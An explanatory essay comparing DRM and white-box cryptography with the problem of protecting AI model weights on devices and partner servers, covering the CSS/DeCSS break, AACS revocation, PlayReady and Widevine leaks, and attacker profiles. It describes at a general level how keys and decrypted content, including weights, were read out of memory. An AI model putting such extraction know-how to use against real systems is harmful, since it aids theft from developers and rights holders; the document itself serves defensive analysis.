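# What DRM and white-box cryptography teach about protecting AI model weights on machines an attacker controls

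## The problem of decrypting a secret on a machine the attacker owns

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology meant to let a device use protected content without letting the device's owner copy it. Film studios, streaming services and software vendors have relied on it for about thirty years. A streaming service sends an encrypted film to a customer's phone or television, and must also send the means of decrypting it so that the customer can watch it. The customer owns the device, can take it apart, and may want to keep a copy.

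Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar problem once a model leaves their own data centres. Some models run on edge devices, meaning phones, PCs, vehicles or other end-user machines. Others run on the machines of a model partner, an organisation that runs the developer's model under contract. In both cases someone else controls the hardware on which the decrypted model has to run.

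### Ordinary encryption and DRM

Encryption normally protects a message between two parties who trust each other with it. When a shopper sends a card number to an online store, both want to keep it secret from an attacker listening on the line. Cory Doctorow contrasted this case with DRM in *drm talk for hp research* (2005). DRM has only a sender and an attacker, and the attacker is also the intended recipient. Encryption still keeps outsiders from reading a film on its way to the customer, but it cannot by itself keep the customer from reading it, because the customer's device needs the key. Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis (2023), in *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems*, therefore count legitimate users among the potential adversaries in a typical DRM threat model, which states who may attack a system and with what powers.

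The usual measure of a cipher's strength assumes that the attacker can't see inside the machine running it. Someone who sees only data encrypted under the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with a 128-bit key would need about 2^128 operations to try every key. Chow, Eisen and colleagues pointed out in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002) that this number falls essentially to zero on a hostile machine, because the attacker can watch the key as the program uses it. Stored keys can also be easy to find, because they look random and most of a program's memory does not. *White-Box Cryptography* (Bos, 2017) describes a method from 1999 that locates keys by that difference alone.

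### Black-box, grey-box and white-box settings

Chow and colleagues, who worked at the Canadian software protection firm Cloakware, sorted attacks by how much of the computation the attacker can see. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the cipher's inputs and outputs. The attacker may only observe these, or may choose inputs and adjust them based on earlier outputs.

In the grey-box setting, the attacker also has a partial view of the internal workings. The attacker measures how long a chip takes to do a calculation or how much power it draws, or induces a fault and studies the incorrect output. Smart cards are the familiar target because banks and broadcasters give them to the public with secret keys inside.

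In the white-box setting the attacker can read, run, pause and alter the program that holds the secret. Chow and colleagues defined it by three assumptions:

- The attacker's software runs with full privileges on the same machine as the cryptographic program and has complete access to its code.
- The attacker can observe the program while it runs with the real key in place.
- The attacker can see every internal detail of the algorithm and change it at will.

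An attacker under these conditions has no reason to measure power consumption, because they can observe the calculation directly. The paper described the attacker's aim as key extraction, which means recovering the secret key, for instance to use it in an ordinary copy of the same cipher on another machine. White-box cryptography is the attempt to write a cipher's code so that the key stays hidden even from this attacker. Its inventors conjectured that no perfect long-term defence against white-box attacks exists, and they proposed regular software updates so that each version would have to resist attack only for a limited period.

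### The key ladder, with one film

A streaming service normally encrypts a film under a content key, distributes the same large file to many customers, and delivers the small content key to each device under separate protection. This relies on a key ladder, a chain of keys in which each key protects the one below it. In *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022) reconstructed the ladder in Widevine, Google's DRM system, which by their estimate runs on more than five billion devices. When a subscriber plays a film on an Android phone, the steps are roughly as follows.

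1. **Root key.** The phone holds a "keybox", a 128-byte record that contains an identifier and a 128-bit AES key. This root key identifies the device and unlocks the keys below it.
2. **Device certificate.** The phone requests a second, replaceable key pair from a provisioning server, usually only once. Keys that the phone derives from the root key authenticate the request and decrypt the reply.
3. **Session key.** When the subscriber presses play, the phone signs a licence request with its device certificate key. The licence server replies with a session key that only this device can decrypt.
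4. **Content key.** Further keys, derived from the session key, decrypt the content key for the film. Control data comes with it and sets how long the key remains valid and what the device may do with it.
5. **Plaintext.** The content key decrypts the film, and the phone decodes and displays the pictures.

The ladder limits how often the root key is used and lets the service change session keys and content keys often. But every key below the root depends on the root staying secret, and the last step always produces a readable film.

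### The same ladder with a model file

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines weights as the learnable parameters of a neural network. These are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. To produce an output, a processor combines the input with these numbers layer by layer, so it must be able to read them each time the model runs.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle keep the weights hidden, because it allows a processor to compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. At present, however, it is too slow for large models. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) puts the overhead at several orders of magnitude. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a run time of several minutes for a single pass through a fully encrypted model of about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current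 standards.

Practical schemes therefore encrypt the file and decrypt it before use, much as a film service does. The format Zhu and colleagues propose gives each tensor (a block of weights) its own random content key, and a master key encrypts those content keys. The master key can be held by a key broker, a server that releases it only after checking a policy. The policy may require a device identifier or remote attestation, which is a signed statement by the hardware about what it is and which software it runs. The loader then decrypts each tensor on first use and keeps the readable copy in memory.

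In *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026), the manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip, which supplies the root key that a file format alone lacks. The developer encrypts the weights under a content key, then encrypts the content key so that only that chip can recover it, and only for one authorised application. The weights are decrypted on their way into the accelerator's internal memory. Nobody has yet made the chip, and the paper's measurements come from substitute hardware. *Amulet* (2025) describes a related design in which the key goes straight into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor area isolated from the operating system.

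These proposals assume different attackers, and the differences matter more than the choice of cipher. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the whole model file but not the keys, and they don't address how to protect key distribution. Their threat model covers a file stolen from a disk or a download server, much as ordinary encryption does. It is far from the white-box setting, because a partner who turns dishonest already has the decrypted tensors in memory. *LoREnc* (2026), a method for encrypting part of a model on user devices, accepts that the device's owner can inspect memory but assumes that trusted hardware keeps the keys safe. Naskar assumes an attacker who controls the operating system and the wiring outside the chip but does not open the chip itself. A vendor could truthfully describe the weights as "encrypted" in all three cases.

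### Four things an attacker can take

A ladder offers several places to steal from, and what the attacker gains depends on the place.

| What the attacker takes | With a film | With a model file |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Every title that licence servers still release to that device | Every model that developers encrypt for that device |
| Content key | One title, often for all customers | One model, or one tensor where each has its own key |
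| Decrypted material | One title, playable without any key | The weights, usable on any suitable machine |
| Working program | Whatever the program can decrypt, wherever a copy will run | The model, wherever the loader and its keys will run |

Patat and colleagues rank loss of the root key as the most severe compromise, because the attacker can derive the other keys in the ladder from it. A content key exposes less, but how much less depends on the service. Rafi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most of the streaming apps it examined used the same keys for a given title for all users. They also cite a 2018 analysis which found that Amazon Music encrypted its entire collection, about 40 million songs, with a single key.

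In code lifting, an attacker copies the protected program and uses it as a decryption tool without learning its key. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography*, argue that a program which resists only key extraction offers no meaningful security in most uses, since a customer can share the whole program instead of the key. They favor binding the program to one device's hardware so that a copy fails elsewhere.

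Hardware binding does not protect the plaintext on the original device. Rafi and colleagues describe a technique from 2013 that tracked data between memory buffers during playback, detected the point of decryption, and copied the decrypted content into a new, unprotected file. Its developers demonstrated it against Amazon Instant Video, Hulu, Netflix and Spotify. Hiding the key perfectly would not have stopped the technique, because it copied the content after decryption.

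The same holds for weights. Naskar loaded three small neural networks on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a board whose main processor and accelerator share one memory, and read back every byte of the weights with ordinary administrator rights and no software exploit. The networks were not encrypted, so the experiment did not break any protection scheme. The result is still relevant to schemes that encrypt the file and then load the decrypted weights in the usual way, because the weights end up in the same readable memory.

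The problem takes a different form on servers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how a typical service loads the weights into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs) at start-up, reads them on every pass and leaves them there for as long as it runs.

A device that protects its playback memory can still leak its root key, which lets the attacker decrypt on another machine without that protection. Chow and colleagues gave this as their reason for caring about key extraction. They argued that an attacker who can only keep using one compromised machine does limited damage, whereas published keys or program parts permit "global cracks" across an installed base of software.

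### Who the attacker is

The white-box setting specifies what an attacker can access, but not how much skill, money and patience the attacker has or why they want to steal the secret.

A curious owner has one device, some spare time and whatever tools are public. They may only want to keep a film after a subscription ends, or see how an app's model works. DRM vendors sometimes say their systems need only stop people like this. Doctorow, in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, objected that ordinary users don't have to break anything and only have to search for a copy that someone more skilled has already extracted. This objection is sound where skilled attackers publish what they take, but weaker where they keep it to themselves.

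An organised pirate group publishes or sells what it extracts. It can buy spare devices that it may ruin, divide the work among specialists and spend months on one product. It also needs future releases, so it has a reason to prefer a root key to a recording of a single film.

An insider at a partner firm may not need to break any technical protection. An administrator who runs the servers can often read their memory as part of the job. The case resembles mobile payments, where, as Alpirez Bock and colleagues note, the attacker and the owner of the application are different people with opposed interests. A partner may intend to honour its contract while one employee copies the weights. Defences against outsiders offer little here, because the partner's own staff have full control of the host operating system. Jain and colleagues, for example, scramble the layout of weights in GPU memory to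 frustrate other cloud customers and anyone tapping the hardware connections, but they state that an attacker with that level of control can defeat the scheme.

States are the most capable attackers. In a report on securing model weights for the policy institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues grade attackers on five levels of operational capacity, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced national agencies. The top level covers operations with about a thousand leading specialists, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* observes that research know-how is spread across documents, code and people's heads, while weights can be isolated as a single digital artefact. This makes weights a convenient target for a state. A state that obtains the file has no need to publish it, so the developer may never learn of the loss. It can also recruit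 the partner's administrator instead of attacking the cryptography.

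## When one break opens every copy: the DVD Content Scramble System

A class break is a single break that defeats every device or copy of the same design. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) gives the example of an operating system flaw that lets an attacker take control of every computer running that system. One skilled person can also turn such an attack into a program that unskilled people can use.

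If an attacker extracts the root key from a single phone, the loss is limited because the streaming service can refuse licences to that phone, and the attacker has to start again on another. The same extraction becomes a class break if many phones share the key, or if the method works on every phone of that model with little extra effort. The Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected films on DVD, suffered both kinds of class break in the autumn of 1999.

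### How CSS worked

The Japanese electronics manufacturers Toshiba and Matsushita developed CSS. After a trial in New York, Kaplan (2000) found in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* that the studios adopted it in 1996 and began selling DVDs in early 1997.

A DVD player did not contact a server. Apart from a key inside the player, everything needed to decrypt the film came on the disc. Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, described the steps:

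1. The player reads a block of data from the disc. The block holds 409 encrypted copies of the disc key, each made with a different player key, and a 5-byte check value called a hash.
2. The player decrypts one copy with its own player key. A player with the key for slot 213 uses the copy in slot 213.
3. The player uses the result to decrypt the hash. If the output equals the disc key itself, the disc key is correct. If not, the player tries the next player key it holds.
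4. The disc key decrypts the title key.
5. The title key, combined with a few unencrypted bytes from each sector of the disc, decrypts the film sector by sector.

The player key was the root key of this ladder, and the title key was the content key. Hoy (1999), president of the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), the industry body that licensed CSS, stated in *John J. Hoy's Declaration for Plaintiffs* that the designers set aside about 400 player keys at the start and that each licensee received its own set. Each disc held only copies of the disc key encrypted under the player keys, so nobody could simply read a player key off a disc, as the computer scientist Touretzky (2001) explained in another court declaration. Hoy's declaration incorrectly states that every disc contained the player keys themselves.

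Player keys differed from product to product. By August 2000 more than five million American households owned a DVD player, and there were at most 409 keys, so many thousands of machines must have shared a key. If one key leaked, the studios could omit its slot from new discs.

### How DeCSS appeared

In the autumn of 1999, the Linux operating system had no DVD player. The CSS licence required manufacturers to keep player keys confidential, but Linux programs often come with source code that anyone can read, which would have exposed the keys. Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, said he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux.

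The Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) sets out the sequence of events, largely from chat logs and emails. On 11 September 1999 Johansen and a contact known as "mdx" discussed looking for a player that protected its keys badly. By 22 September a third person, "the nomad", had the CSS decryption code. He had obtained it by reverse engineering a software DVD player, which means working out from the finished program how it operates. The player came from Xing Technology, a subsidiary of the American company RealNetworks.

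CSS also required the disc drive and the player software to authenticate each other before playback. Derek Fawcus, another programmer, had already written code for this step. Johansen combined the two pieces of code and added a user interface to make DeCSS, a Windows program that saved a decrypted copy of a film to the hard disk. He published it on 6 October 1999.

Using DeCSS required no knowledge of cryptography. Kaplan recorded that the studios' expert downloaded it in seconds and decrypted a shop-bought film in 20 to 45 minutes, with almost no difference in picture quality.

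The source code of DeCSS contained a Xing player key. Johansen uploaded the source by mistake on 6 October and soon deleted it, because he and his contacts feared that DVD CCA would identify the key and withdraw it. On 7 October Brian Demsky, who had downloaded DeCSS, told Johansen that he had written a program to identify the other player keys, so that DeCSS could survive a withdrawal. By 9 October he had about 400 of them. An anonymous sender posted the source again on 25 October, which irritated Johansen, but by then the reason for hiding it had gone.

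The court did not describe Demsky's method, but Stevenson explained why one working player key is enough to find the rest. That key reveals the disc key, and every other slot on the disc contains an encrypted copy of the same disc key. The attacker can therefore try candidate player keys until one matches the contents of another slot, without examining a second player. One pass through all possible keys can test every slot at once.

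### The evidence about the Xing player

Press reports at the time blamed a single careless licensee. Patrizio's *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch* (Wired, 2 November 1999) reported that a licensee had "inadvertently neglected to encrypt the decryption key". The Register's *RealNetworks subsidiary's gaffe led to DVD crack* (1999) named Xing and traced the claim, through Wired, to the hackers. Another Wired article, excerpted in Linux Today's *The DVD Hack*, added that all the other Windows players had encrypted their keys. According to Linux Today's *DVD encryption hacked*, CNN wrote only that Xing had not adequately safeguarded its keys.

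Court records confirm that Xing was the source. Hoy swore in December 1999, though only "on information and belief", that the information came from Xing's software. The Oslo court relied on Johansen's testimony and a chat log from 24 September, and an appeal court reached the same view in December 2003. *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) summarises the appeal court's finding that "the nomad" had used player keys from a Xing player, among others.

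Less evidence supports the claim that Xing left its key entirely unencrypted while every competitor encrypted theirs. The appeal judgment mentions an allegation that the keys were more or less openly accessible, but the outcome did not depend on it.

The records also disagree about who did what. Kaplan found that Johansen and two others reverse engineered the player together, and Hoy accused Johansen of posting the source code on 25 October. The Oslo court credited the reverse engineering to "the nomad" and found that Johansen did not make that posting. The court's account is better supported because the court had the chat logs from those weeks.

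Xing's mistake probably affected when CSS was broken more than whether it was. Even an encrypted key would have been exposed in memory during playback, as in any white-box setting. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) argued that disguising the code delayed hackers by only "a couple of extra weeks". He offered no measurements, but another group had released a program that decrypted some DVDs before DeCSS appeared.

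### Stevenson's attack on the cipher

The posting of 25 October let outsiders examine the CSS cipher for the first time, and the programmer Frank Stevenson soon found a serious weakness. On 30 October he reported in *More on CSS* (Stevenson, 1999) that he could recover a 40-bit key from six known bytes. His full paper followed on 8 November.

CSS used a stream cipher, which expands a short key into a long series of bytes and combines them with the data. It produced this series by adding the outputs of two shift registers, simple circuits that hold a row of bits and generate new bits from the old ones. One register held 17 bits and the other 25. One bit in each was fixed, which left 16 and 24 bits for the key, or 40 in total.

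A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, but an attacker needs at most 2^16 guesses, or 65,536, because they can guess the contents of the smaller register alone. For each guess, the attacker subtracts that register's output from the first three known bytes to get the contents of the larger register. The attacker then checks the guess against the other three known bytes.

CSS added a scrambling step when it encrypted keys. Stevenson showed that an attacker who knows a key in both encrypted and decrypted form can undo this step with 256 guesses. An attacker with one player key could therefore derive the others with very little computation.

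He then attacked the hash. It let a player recognise the correct disc key, and an attacker could use it for the same test. Even without another weakness in the cipher, an attacker could have tried all 2^40 disc keys against the hash. Stevenson reduced the work to about 2^25 steps, or 34 million, by guessing the smaller register and one intermediate byte and looking up much of the rest in prepared tables. This took less than 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary PC processor of the time. The method sometimes produced several candidate keys, and a trial decryption of the film showed which was correct.

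| What the attacker starts with | What the attacker recovers | Work |
|---|---|---|
| The hash on a disc, trying every key | The disc key | 2^40 |
| One working player key and a disc | Another player key | 2^8 guesses for the scrambling, then about 2^16 for the cipher |
| The hash on a disc, using Stevenson's method | The disc key | 2^25 |

Because the hash was stored on the disc, the attack on it let a program decrypt the film without a player key. DVD CCA could block a stolen player key by omitting its slot from new discs, but it could not omit the hash, because licensed players used it to check that they had decrypted the disc key correctly.

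### What the lawsuits stopped

In January 2000 the studios won an injunction that forced the hacker magazine *2600* to remove DeCSS from its website, but by July its list of links to other copies had grown to nearly five hundred. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice, and DVD CCA dropped a four-year trade-secret case in 2004, as CDRinfo's *DVD Copy Control Association drops DVD copying case* reported. The law worked better against a company with a product to sell. In its *Memorandum & Order* (2009), the United States District Court for the Northern District of California barred RealNetworks, Xing's parent company in 1999, from selling its own DVD-copying program.

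### Which faults a modern cipher would have cured

The key was only 40 bits long, which Stevenson attributed to US export rules meant to keep exported encryption breakable. A fast home computer in 1999 could try every 40-bit key in about a day. A 128-bit cipher such as AES would have fixed this weakness, because Demsky could not have searched for the other player keys and the hash would have been no practical help to an attacker.

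**Secret cipher.** A full search would still have broken a sound cipher with a 40-bit key, but it would have taken longer than 18 seconds. The designers kept the algorithm secret, so independent cryptographers could not find the weakness before the studios released films that depended on the cipher. Using a modern cipher that had already survived public examination would have fixed this fault too.

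A modern cipher would not have helped, because one player key opened every disc that carried a slot for it. Schneier called this a "global secret" and wrote that the scheme would have been flawed even with triple-DES, a much stronger cipher. CSS's successor, AACS, used AES, but an attacker still captured a key from the memory of a software player, according to CDRinfo.

DVD films were only as safe as the worst-protected player, because any player's key could open the same films. DVD CCA (1999) counted more than 400 licensees, though not all of them held player keys. As an illustration, if 100 companies held keys and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking one, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

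Software players made this worse. Experts who reported to the Norwegian prosecutors concluded that a player built in tamperproof hardware could protect its keys and the decrypted film, but a software-only player could hardly do so. CSS nevertheless gave both kinds of player equally powerful keys, a weakness that a stronger cipher would not have fixed.

A developer that sends one model to many partners faces the same problem. Giving each partner a separate root key, as in Naskar's chip design, prevents one partner's key from opening another partner's file. But the decrypted weights are the same at every site, so a leak from the least careful partner exposes the model that all of them hold.

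CSS had no usable way to revoke a leaked key. The studios did stop using the Xing key, according to Touretzky, and players that relied on it could not play new films. This hurt Xing's customers but did little against copying, because attackers already had the other player keys and soon needed none. With a strong modern cipher, an attacker who had only the Xing key could not have decrypted new releases until someone extracted another key. The Xing key would still have decrypted discs already sold, since nobody can change a disc after it has been pressed.

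## Revoking and replacing keys after a break

Revocation means refusing new content or licences to a key, device or software version known to be compromised. CSS had no usable way to do this. Its successor, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), protected films on HD DVD and Blu-ray from 2006 and moved to 128-bit AES. Its designers assumed that attackers would break some players, so they included a way to stop those players from decrypting future discs without affecting other players.

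### The AACS key ladder

As with CSS, the player supplies its own keys and finds everything else on the disc.

1. **Device keys.** The AACS Licensing Authority, the industry body behind the system, issues a set of 253 device keys for a player. Together they serve as its root key.
2. **Processing key.** The disc carries a media key block, a table with one entry for each group of players that may play the disc. The player finds an entry for a group it belongs to and computes that group's processing key from one of its device keys.
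3. **Media key.** The processing key decrypts the entry, which contains the media key. Every entry contains the same media key, encrypted for a different group.
4. **Volume unique key.** The player combines the media key with an identifier that the disc drive releases only to licensed software.
5. **Title keys.** The volume unique key decrypts up to 64 title keys. These are the content keys for the video.

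To revoke a player, the authority issues a new media key block whose groups all exclude that player. The revoked player can still read the block but cannot decrypt any entry in it.

Giving every permitted player its own entry would put millions of entries in the block, so AACS uses a subset-difference tree, which can address nearly all players at once.

### An example with eight players

Suppose eight players, numbered 1 to 8, are at the bottom of a binary tree. The top node covers all eight, the two nodes below it cover players 1–4 and 5–8, and the four nodes below those cover one pair each. Each entry in the media key block addresses all the players under some node A except those under another node B.

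If the authority revokes player 3, one entry is enough, addressed to "everyone except player 3". The other seven players must be able to compute the key for this group, and player 3 must not. The tree achieves this as follows:

- For each node A, the authority picks a random secret and derives a label from it for every node below A, working down the tree with a one-way function. Anyone who has a label can compute the labels beneath it, but not the one above it or the one beside it.
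- The label of node B in this series gives the key for the group "A except B".
- Each player receives, for every node A above it, the labels of the nodes that branch off the path from A down to that player. It never receives a label on its own path.

In the series that starts at the top node, player 4 holds the label for player 3, because player 3 branches off player 4's path at the last step. Player 6 holds the label for the half 1–4 and derives player 3's label from it in two steps. Player 3 holds labels for the half 5–8, the pair 1–2 and player 4, and can't derive its own label from any of them.

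Player 3 stores six labels: three from the top node's series, two from the series for players 1–4 and one from the series for its own pair. It also stores a spare key for when the authority has revoked nobody. In a tree with d levels below the top, a player stores d(d + 1)/2 labels. The 253 device keys in AACS match a tree with 22 levels below the top, which has room for about 4.2 million players.

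The number of entries depends on which players the authority revokes:

| Revoked | Groups that receive an entry | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–8 except 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1–2 except 1; 3–4 except 3; 1–8 except 1–4 | 3 |

Revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries in the block, however many players exist. The paths from the top node to the revoked players fork at most r − 1 times. Each fork adds at most two entries, and one more may be needed for the players outside the topmost fork, which gives 2(r − 1) + 1 = 2r − 1. Revoking 1,000 players would take at most 1,999 entries, or about 32 kilobytes at 16 bytes for each encrypted media key, a negligible addition to a film of many gigabytes.

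The drawback of the short block is that, when player 3 is the only one revoked, the other seven all use the same processing key. If an attacker extracts that key from any of them and publishes it, it opens every disc with that block. The authority cannot tell from the key alone which of the seven players leaked it, and has to find out another way before it can revoke that player.

### BackupHDDVD and the leaks of 2007

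On 18 December 2006, a video appeared on YouTube showing a program called BackupHDDVD decrypting a film and copying it to a hard disk. The program's anonymous author, muslix64, posted it two days later. muslix64 complained that PC players reduced the picture quality, or would not play discs at all, unless the monitor and video card supported a particular copy-protection standard, and few did at the time.

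BackupHDDVD used an ordinary AES library to decrypt a disc's video with keys the user had to supply. muslix64 explained that a software player has to hold these keys in memory during playback. For several weeks nobody else reported finding any. In mid-January 2007 another forum member published a volume key and described how to find it, and others soon posted keys for more films.

These keys sit below the media key block on the ladder, so revoking a player did not affect them. But each set opened only one title, so attackers needed a new leak for every release. On 13 February they published the processing key for the first media key block. This key opened every AACS disc released up to then. Device keys from the PC player WinDVD followed later that month. In March someone posted the private key that another PC player, PowerDVD, used to identify itself to disc drives.

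The authority acknowledged the attacks on 24 January and urged software vendors to limit the availability of keys in memory. On 16 April it announced that it had revoked the device keys of both PC players. Users had to install free updates, which contained new keys and protected them better, before they could play new discs. Attackers opened the new block on 17 May, five days before the official release of the first films that used it.

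The cycle then repeated:

| Media key block | First discs | First known circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 |
| Version 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 |
| Version 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 |
| Version 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 |
| Version 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 |
| Version 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 |

The circumvention dates do not all measure the same thing. Those for versions 7 and 8 come from posts on the forum of SlySoft, which sold a decryption program called AnyDVD HD. Those for versions 9 and 12 record successes reported on a public forum, and private attackers may have succeeded earlier. SlySoft claimed that revocation would not affect its product, but outsiders could not verify this because it gave no details of its method. This secrecy also made revocation harder, since the authority can't revoke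 a leaked key without knowing which one it is.

### What revocation does not protect

Revocation protects what a publisher or service issues afterwards, but never what an attacker has already decrypted. Discs and streaming differ in how revocation affects material that has been distributed in encrypted form but that the attacker has not yet decrypted.

Old AACS discs stay exposed, as old CSS discs did. The processing key published in February 2007 still opens discs made with the first media key block, including copies an attacker buys years after the revocation. A streaming service can do better, because a device has to request a licence before it can play even an old title. The service can refuse requests from a revoked device, which then gets no further content keys. Any content key the attacker already holds still decrypts the matching file, unless the service re-encrypts the film under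 a new key.

A developer can likewise withhold the next version of a model from a partner whose root key has leaked, but cannot recall weights that someone has already decrypted and copied. This matters more for weights than for films, since a developer may have only one or two files worth stealing.

### When Microsoft revokes a PlayReady certificate

Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon's Prime Video use PlayReady, Microsoft's DRM system. A PlayReady device identifies itself to a licence server with a certificate. Microsoft maintains a list of revoked certificates and requires companies that run licence servers to update their copies once a week, according to Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation*. The servers refuse licences to any device whose certificate is on the list. Since version 4.3 of the server software, however, a company may exempt individual entries and keep serving those devices.

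Microsoft states in its documentation that revocation "may" follow when it identifies a client with compromised security, but it sets no threshold. A more specific account comes second-hand from Security Explorations, a research lab that studies pay-TV and streaming security. In a 2024 statement, reproduced in Bournemouth University's *Microsoft PlayReady deficiencies / content key sniffing on Windows*, the lab quotes Microsoft as giving two grounds for revoking a certificate: "a large amount of real-world piracy" and strong pressure from content owners or providers. On these criteria, proof that an attacker has extracted a key is not enough to trigger revocation.

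Security Explorations had learned this from a case involving the broadcaster Canal+ in Poland. In 2022 the lab used vulnerabilities that had gone unpatched for three years to obtain a private PlayReady key from a Canal+ set-top box. It then made up a device identity. The licence server did not check whether the identity belonged to a subscriber, so the lab gained access to the whole video-on-demand library.

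According to Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady*, Microsoft agreed that the certificate was compromised but decided not to revoke it immediately. It saw no sign of large-scale piracy, and the lab expected it to wait until the box's manufacturer had fixed the fault. Waiting can be defended because the certificate belonged to a group of boxes, and revoking it could have cut off paying customers whose boxes nobody had attacked. But in late March 2024 the lab's demonstration still worked, and Microsoft had not revoked any certificates.

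Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* records that Microsoft revoked the set-top box identity on 12 August 2024, about two years after the lab's report. The lab states that it got its program working again in less than an hour by switching to the identity of an ordinary Windows 10 PC, whose private keys it had extracted in separate research. The server accepted this identity because certificates for Windows PCs and Canal+ boxes lead back to the same root key, and the server did not restrict the service to set-top boxes. Hundreds of millions of Windows identities share that root, and the lab concluded that revoking any one certificate was "rather irrelevant". Microsoft did not regard the shared root as a bug.

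Nearly all of this account comes from Security Explorations, which had asked Microsoft for a commercial agreement before it would share its later findings. The workaround still suggests that any revocation scheme must make a replacement identity hard to get. An AACS attacker needed a new leak after each revocation, whereas in the Canal+ case the lab already had a suitable replacement from its other work.

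### The certificates posted on GitHub in 2025

In the summer of 2025, a GitHub account published a list of PlayReady certificates at two security levels, SL2000 for software-only DRM and SL3000 for hardware-backed DRM. Hardware-backed DRM keeps keys and decrypted content inside protected hardware, and studios rely on it for their highest-quality releases. TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* described the response at the end of July.

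Microsoft sent a takedown notice to its subsidiary GitHub, which removed the SL3000 list and two copies of it. TorrentFreak took the notice as confirmation that the certificates were genuine. The notice did not mention the SL2000 certificates, which were still online when TorrentFreak published its report. There had been an earlier leak, and Microsoft (2024) had sent GitHub a notice about repositories of SL2000 material the previous December. The original source of the 2025 list is unknown, according to Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025).

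A takedown removes a copy of a certificate from one website, but anyone who downloaded it earlier can still use it unless Microsoft revokes the certificate. Neither report mentions Microsoft doing so.

Amazon acted against the users instead. TorrentFreak saw an email from Amazon indefinitely suspending a Prime Video account for breaking its rule against circumventing DRM, and reported that users of other circumvention tools had also lost their accounts. Amazon could do this because people using the leaked certificates still had to request licences from its servers. Disc publishers can't suspend users this way because disc players don't request licences from a server.

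### Replacing Widevine modules and serving old phones

Google can also replace the software that holds the keys. In desktop browsers, Widevine is software-only DRM, which attackers have broken repeatedly. It runs in a content decryption module, a component that requests licences and decrypts video. When Google finds a security problem, it distributes a new module through browser updates and sets a date after which licence servers should refuse the old ones.

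Axinom's *DRM Announcements*, a series of notices from a DRM service provider, lists four such replacements. Google set the revocation dates for December 2022, October 2024, April 2025 and 20 January 2026. It allowed six weeks between the new module's first stable release and the revocation of its predecessors in 2022, and twelve weeks for the January 2026 revocation. A longer interval cuts off fewer viewers but gives attackers more time to exploit a module that Google already knows is vulnerable.

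Google also ended offline playback in desktop browsers by removing support for stored licences, starting with the Chrome version due in September 2025. Axinom gives no reason, but the change helps revocation, because a device with a stored licence can keep playing a film without contacting a server that might refuse it.

Some machines cannot run the update. The module released in August 2024 did not work on Windows 7 or 8. Axinom told services that still wanted to reach viewers on those systems to override the revocation, but warned that this risked losing content through a module known to be vulnerable.

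Many streaming services had already made that choice on phones. In *WideLeak*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque tested ten Android streaming apps on a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone that no longer received updates. It ran Widevine 3.1.0 when the current version was 15.0. Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to give the phone valid credentials. The other seven apps, including Netflix, Hulu and Amazon Prime Video, played their films.

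The researchers then recovered the phone's root key and used it to obtain unprotected films from six of those seven services. The exception was Amazon, whose app used its own embedded copy of Widevine. The services sent this phone only lower-quality video, so the best copies were 960 by 540 pixels. These tests date from about 2021, and services may have changed their policies since.

Google patched the flaw after the researchers reported it, but phones that no longer receive updates never get the patch. The remaining defence was for each service to refuse licences to those phones, which meant turning away some paying customers. Patat and colleagues concluded that many services cared more about reaching those customers than about applying Widevine's revocation rules.

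## Hiding a key inside a program: white-box cryptography

White-box cryptography tries to prevent key leaks on devices that have no protected hardware, while revocation limits the damage after a leak. An ordinary software player loads its key into memory, which is where attackers found AACS keys in 2007. The vendor of a white-box program instead blends the key into the program's data before shipping, and the program decrypts without ever reassembling the key. Chow and colleagues published the first designs in 2002, one for AES and one for the older cipher DES.

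### Key extraction and code lifting as separate goals

Key extraction gives an attacker a 16-byte key that works in any ordinary AES program, while code lifting gives them only a working copy of the white-box program. A design can resist key extraction and still be vulnerable to code lifting.

The 2002 designs aimed mainly to prevent key extraction. In *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues conceded that an attacker could still use the installed program to decrypt. But a large program is harder to share than a short key, which fits in a forum post.

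One defence against code lifting is incompressibility. The designer makes the program very large and ensures that an attacker cannot produce a much smaller program that does the same job. This is more demanding than resisting key extraction. An attacker who extracts an AES key can replace the large program with the key and a few kilobytes of public code, so an incompressible program must also resist key extraction. But a program that resists key extraction may still be small enough to copy in a second.

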